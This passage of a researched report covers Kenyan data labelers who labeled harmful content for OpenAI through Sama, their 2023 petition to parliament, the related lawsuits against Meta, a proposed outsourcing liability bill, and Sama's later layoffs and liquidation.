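The special training improved results on a harder test, in which the model had to apply several policies to each text and was counted as correct only if it got every one right. The larger safeguard model did this 46.3 percent of the time, compared with 32.5 percent for the general model. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, reached 52.2 percent. OpenAI had trained it by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts, so people still had to judge examples first.

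OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the policy-reading models, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. It sent about that many passages to Nairobi. Because the policy-reading models are also slower and more expensive to run, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out text on subjects such as self-harm, and has Safety Reasoner examine only that text.

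Other researchers have made similar trade-offs. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a moderation system that compares each new post with a library of earlier decisions. Moderators can change the rules by editing the library, without retraining the model. But the researchers first trained part of the system on 100,000 annotated posts and built a test set of 50,000 more.

In 2023, Hao told the Wall Street Journal's podcast that demand for this work would keep growing, because users would find new ways to abuse chatbots and every filter update would need more labels. She was right that the filters would need constant updating, but many updates no longer require a new round of mass labeling. People must still write the policies, settle borderline cases and check the models' mistakes. They will probably read less for each change in the rules, though some of what they read will be the hardest material.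 OpenAI has not said who its experts are or how many harmful passages they read.

People in Kenya still do disturbing work for AI companies. For *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who used to spend eight hours a day watching pornography and describing each frame for a data labeling company. After his shift, he played the part of an AI sex chatbot, exchanging messages with users under different personas. Koebler reports that Asia developed insomnia and PTSD, and that labelers in Kenya often earn a few dollars a day.

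The work is also unreliable. A former moderator for another large outsourcing firm in Nairobi said in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) that she had spent months at a time "on the bench", waiting for work without a stable income. Asia no longer works for AI companies and is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, better mental health care and an end to strict confidentiality agreements.

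## The petition to parliament and the question of who is responsible

On July 11, 2023, Richard Mathenge, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya petitioned Kenya's National Assembly on behalf of the team that had worked on the OpenAI project. Their lawyer was Mercy Mutemi, managing partner of the Nairobi firm Nzili & Sumbi Advocates. Foxglove, a British nonprofit that campaigns against abuses by technology companies, backed them. Mutemi's firm and Foxglove were already helping former Facebook moderators sue Meta and Sama.

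*Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023) gives the fullest account of the petition. The workers alleged that Sama had hired them on temporary contracts that did not properly describe the job. They also alleged that it had sent them home when the OpenAI contract ended, although they were already seriously ill. *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* (Nairobi News) reports that they also accused Sama of letting them go without paying everything it owed. The complaint about being sent home does not apply to everyone, since Sama offered Kairu other work. Payroll records could settle the complaint about unpaid money, but neither side has published a figure.

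The petitioners asked the Assembly to:

- investigate working conditions at Sama and at other companies in Kenya that moderate content or do AI work for Meta, TikTok, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI
- examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected the young Kenyans doing this work
- propose withdrawing the licenses of companies that contribute to their exploitation
- pass a law to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work
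- amend the Employment Act of 2007 to protect outsourced workers
- amend occupational health law so that exposure to harmful content counts as an occupational hazard

The last change would probably have helped labelers most directly. If harmful content were a recognized hazard, an employer would presumably have to limit workers' exposure to it no matter how well the job paid, much as a factory has to limit exposure to dust or noise.

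The requests reported in the press did not include compensation. Parliament can question officials and change the law, but people who want damages generally have to go to court. Nairobi News reported that the four had not sued Sama or OpenAI. They also did not want foreign companies to leave. A worker quoted in The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* welcomed investors who create jobs for young people, as long as the conditions were decent.

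OpenAI told ITWeb Africa that the labeling was "challenging work", that the annotators' efforts had been "immensely valuable", and that people should do such work "humanely and willingly". It did not offer the petitioners anything. Sama does not seem to have publicly replied to the petition itself, beyond generally defending its pay and counseling. Condia reported that Sama had earlier said it offered "a full benefits and pension package".

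### What parliament did with the petition

Parliament appears to have taken no action on the Sama workers' petition. In Kenya, the Speaker or another member presents a petition to the House, which normally refers it to the Public Petitions Committee. The committee then has roughly three months to report. The National Assembly's *Petitions Tracker 2025* (2025) lists 86 petitions that members presented between November 2022 and April 2025, with their status on July 1, 2025, but the workers' petition is not among them. No hearing, committee report or vote on it is publicly known.

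The list is good evidence, but nearly 30 of the petition numbers for 2023 are missing, including 37, 38, 39 and 42, which fall around the time the workers filed. The Assembly does not explain why. The workers' petition may have received one of the missing numbers and stalled before anyone presented it. A member could also have presented it after July 2025, though that seems unlikely two years after the workers filed it.

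Delays are common, and 39 of the 86 petitions were still pending on the date of the list. One of them, which asked for a law on robotics and artificial intelligence, had been waiting since November 2023. But the Assembly did deal with other petitions about technology. Five weeks after the Sama workers filed theirs, the Speaker presented a consultant's request to ban TikTok in Kenya, and the committee reported on it in September 2024, ten months late. Motorcycle riders who work through delivery and ride-hailing apps petitioned for legal recognition and protection, and the House adopted a motion on their petition in April 2025, less than seven months after the Speaker presented it. So the subject alone does not explain why the labelers' request made no progress.

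### The client and the contractor

The workers and their supporters hold OpenAI responsible as well as Sama. The petitioners wrote that American technology companies use outsourcing to export harmful and dangerous work to young Kenyans, who lack the protection given to full-time employees. Mutemi told ITWeb Africa that these companies took huge profits out of the country and left the workers who had generated those profits "jobless and broken". Foxglove's director, Martha Dark, asked lawmakers to reform the outsourcing model.

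OpenAI had already told TIME in January 2023 that Sama managed the workers' pay and was responsible for their mental health care. Outsourcing normally works this way. The client buys a service, and the contractor, which employs the staff and knows the local labor market, looks after them.

The workers complain about both the material, which came from OpenAI, and the conditions in which they read it, which Sama set, so neither company can explain the alleged harm by blaming only the other. OpenAI's wellness standards for annotators do not make it their employer, but they do make it hard to argue that Sama alone was responsible for the workers' welfare.

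Secrecy makes it harder for workers to hold a client to account. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2025) summarizes an investigation from the same year by the news site Rest of World. The investigation found that contracts often limit what outsourcing firms may say, which lets technology companies distance themselves from the workers legally and ethically. Until the Nairobi labelers learned who the client was, they could hardly have complained to OpenAI about their workload or asked whether Sama was meeting its standards.

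Kenya's government has reasons to be careful with the clients. Fairwork puts youth unemployment at 11.9 percent and reports that President William Ruto has promised a million jobs through IT-enabled services, with priority for outsourcing companies such as Sama. The national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 also presents AI work as a remedy for unemployment. If clients were held responsible for all their contractors' failings, some might take the work elsewhere. But the petitioners mainly asked for minimum standards, and clients that already require their contractors to treat people well would have little to fear from those.

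### Organizing and the lawsuits against Meta

Facebook moderators at Sama had begun to organize before the OpenAI project began. In 2019, according to Musau, a South African moderator named Daniel Motaung started a group to negotiate over pay and mental health care. The workers say that Facebook and Sama ignored the group's demands, broke it up and forced Motaung to leave Kenya. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT decided to register a content moderators' union. The four petitioners were involved in the union, and Foxglove supported it. The Data Labelers Association now campaigns for annotation workers.

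No Kenyan court is known to have considered the OpenAI labelers' complaints, and no labeler appears to have sued OpenAI since 2023. The closest legal test is the litigation over Facebook moderation. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* covers that litigation up to March 2026.

Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, union busting, irregular pay and poor mental health support. His lawyers argued that misleading job advertisements, which did not warn applicants about the nature of the work, amounted to forced labor. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The labelers' complaint about their contracts resembles the one about the advertisements, although several of them already worked at Sama when the OpenAI work began.

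In March 2023, after Meta decided to close the moderation hub that Sama ran for it, 183 moderators (185 in some reports) brought a second case. They alleged that Sama had dismissed them unfairly and that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

Meta argued in both cases that Kenyan courts could not hear claims against it because it was not based in Kenya. In the second case, it also argued that it did not employ the moderators. The Employment and Labour Relations Court disagreed. In Motaung's case, Justice Jacob Gakeri accepted in February 2023 that Meta offered its products to the Kenyan public and earned advertising revenue from them. In the second case, a judge found that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's software to review posts.

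In June 2023, Justice Byram Ongaya of that court ordered Meta to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological care for the moderators, and ordered Sama to keep paying them. The order was temporary, pending a full decision, but it made Meta, the client, responsible for the kind of care that OpenAI says was its own contractor's job. The two sides then tried mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice, but it failed, and Mutemi accused the companies of stalling. In December 2023, the court refused the moderators' request to hold Meta in contempt.

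In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to stop the two cases. The ruling settled only whether a Kenyan court could hear the moderators' claims, not whether Meta or Sama had broken the law. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court rejected the same argument about jurisdiction in a separate case over Facebook posts that allegedly fueled violence in Ethiopia. Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case* notes that Kenyan courts had already dismissed the argument three times in the moderators' cases.

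Justice Nduma Nderi was due to rule in both moderators' cases on February 12, 2026, but the court postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). No final judgment was publicly known by late 2026. Another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama's Kenyan company for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million, or more than $900,000 per moderator), according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

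The labelers could use some of this reasoning against OpenAI, but they would probably have a harder case. Meta had long offered its services in Kenya when Sama's moderators reviewed posts there. OpenAI's main link to Kenya during the project may have been the labeling, since it launched ChatGPT eight months after Sama delivered its last labels. It is also unclear whose software the labelers used. But OpenAI supplied the texts and the categories, and a court might treat that as enough control over the work. The Facebook moderators' cases make a lawsuit against OpenAI more plausible, but they don't show that it would succeed.

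### A bill to move liability to the contractor

Soon after the Court of Appeal's decision, Kenyan lawmakers proposed the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* describes the bill as a measure to regulate outsourcing companies amid concern about their workers. Mutura (2025), in *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*, describes it as a way to protect international companies from lawsuits over labor and human rights violations. Both descriptions can be right, because a law that makes only the outsourcing firm liable for its employees' claims frees the client from them.

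The Sama workers had asked for the Employment Act to give outsourced workers more protection. The bill would have done almost the reverse, by leaving them fewer companies to sue.

Thirty-five technology workers, including content moderators and ride-hailing workers, asked the High Court in September 2025 to stop the National Assembly from considering the bill. They said the Senate had rushed it through without consulting the public. The Oversight Lab, a group that challenges technology companies' exploitation of workers, supported them. According to the workers' account, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Ruto had announced on December 9, 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. They also said the majority leader had confirmed that technology companies were threatening to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed.

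Sama depended on a few large foreign clients and stood to gain if they felt safe in Kenya. This may explain Ruto's reported promise, even though the bill would leave Sama to face its workers' claims alone. The threat to withdraw shows what the companies wanted from lawmakers, but it is weaker evidence of what they would have done if the bill had failed.

The court scheduled a hearing for October 14, 2025. It is not clear how the challenge ended or whether the bill became law.

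### Sama's layoffs and liquidation

In April 2026, Meta ended its contract with Sama, and Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi. Sama said it had tried and failed to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

Kamau (2026), in *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator*, describes the work as content moderation, but much of it was probably data labeling, since Sama stopped moderating Facebook posts in March 2023. A newsletter item, Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026), reports that Meta paused its work with Sama in March 2026 after allegations that workers had to view private footage from Meta's smart glasses. If so, this dispute may have contributed more to Meta's departure than the years of litigation did, but a newsletter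 is weak evidence.

The accounts of the notice period also differ. The newsletter says the workers had six days. Kamau writes that Sama told them about the layoffs on a Wednesday in mid-April, and that the layoffs would take effect at the end of the month, which would be about two weeks' notice.

Sama defended its pay, benefits and counseling much as it had in 2023, according to Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*. Radio Generation's *Mutemi* reported that Mutemi, by then executive director of The Oversight Lab, blamed structural problems beyond any one company. The layoffs support part of that argument, because a single client's decision put more than a thousand people out of work.

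At the time, Sama said it would continue data annotation and model evaluation, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Less than seven months later, on November 9, Perrigo reported that Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets, citing a letter to creditors that TIME had seen. Sama gave lawsuits as a reason. The lawsuits must have cost it money and may have frightened off clients, but losing Meta's business probably mattered at least as much.

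How the liquidation affects former workers depends partly on which of Sama's companies it covers and which country's law applies. Neither is publicly clear. Sama had its headquarters in San Francisco, but the labelers' contracts were with Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, which is also the company that the Facebook moderators are suing.

If Kenyan law applies, the workers could face a long wait. Chambers' *Insolvency 2025*, a legal guide, explains that people cannot enforce contracts with a company in liquidation without permission from the court or the liquidator. The liquidator collects and sells the assets, then distributes the proceeds in an order fixed by the Insolvency Act. Former workers would therefore probably need permission to pursue claims against Sama, and even if they won, they might receive only part of the award.

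Liquidation can be slow. Creditors of another Kenyan company, the property firm Banda Homes, were due to meet its liquidator on November 17, 2026, in an insolvency case that dates from 2021, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The meeting notice did not include the amount the firm owed or the value of its assets.

The Facebook moderators are also suing Meta, which can pay. The OpenAI labelers are not known to have sued anyone. To get money from Sama, they would have to file a claim in its liquidation, and a claim against OpenAI would require a new case. They may also need Sama's records of pay, counseling and complaints as evidence, which could be harder to get once the company has closed.

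Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are still seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab called for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies involved and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The group argued that the present system leaves workers chasing a contractor, Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*. The four Sama workers had already asked for investigations and new rules in their petition to parliament more than three years earlier.
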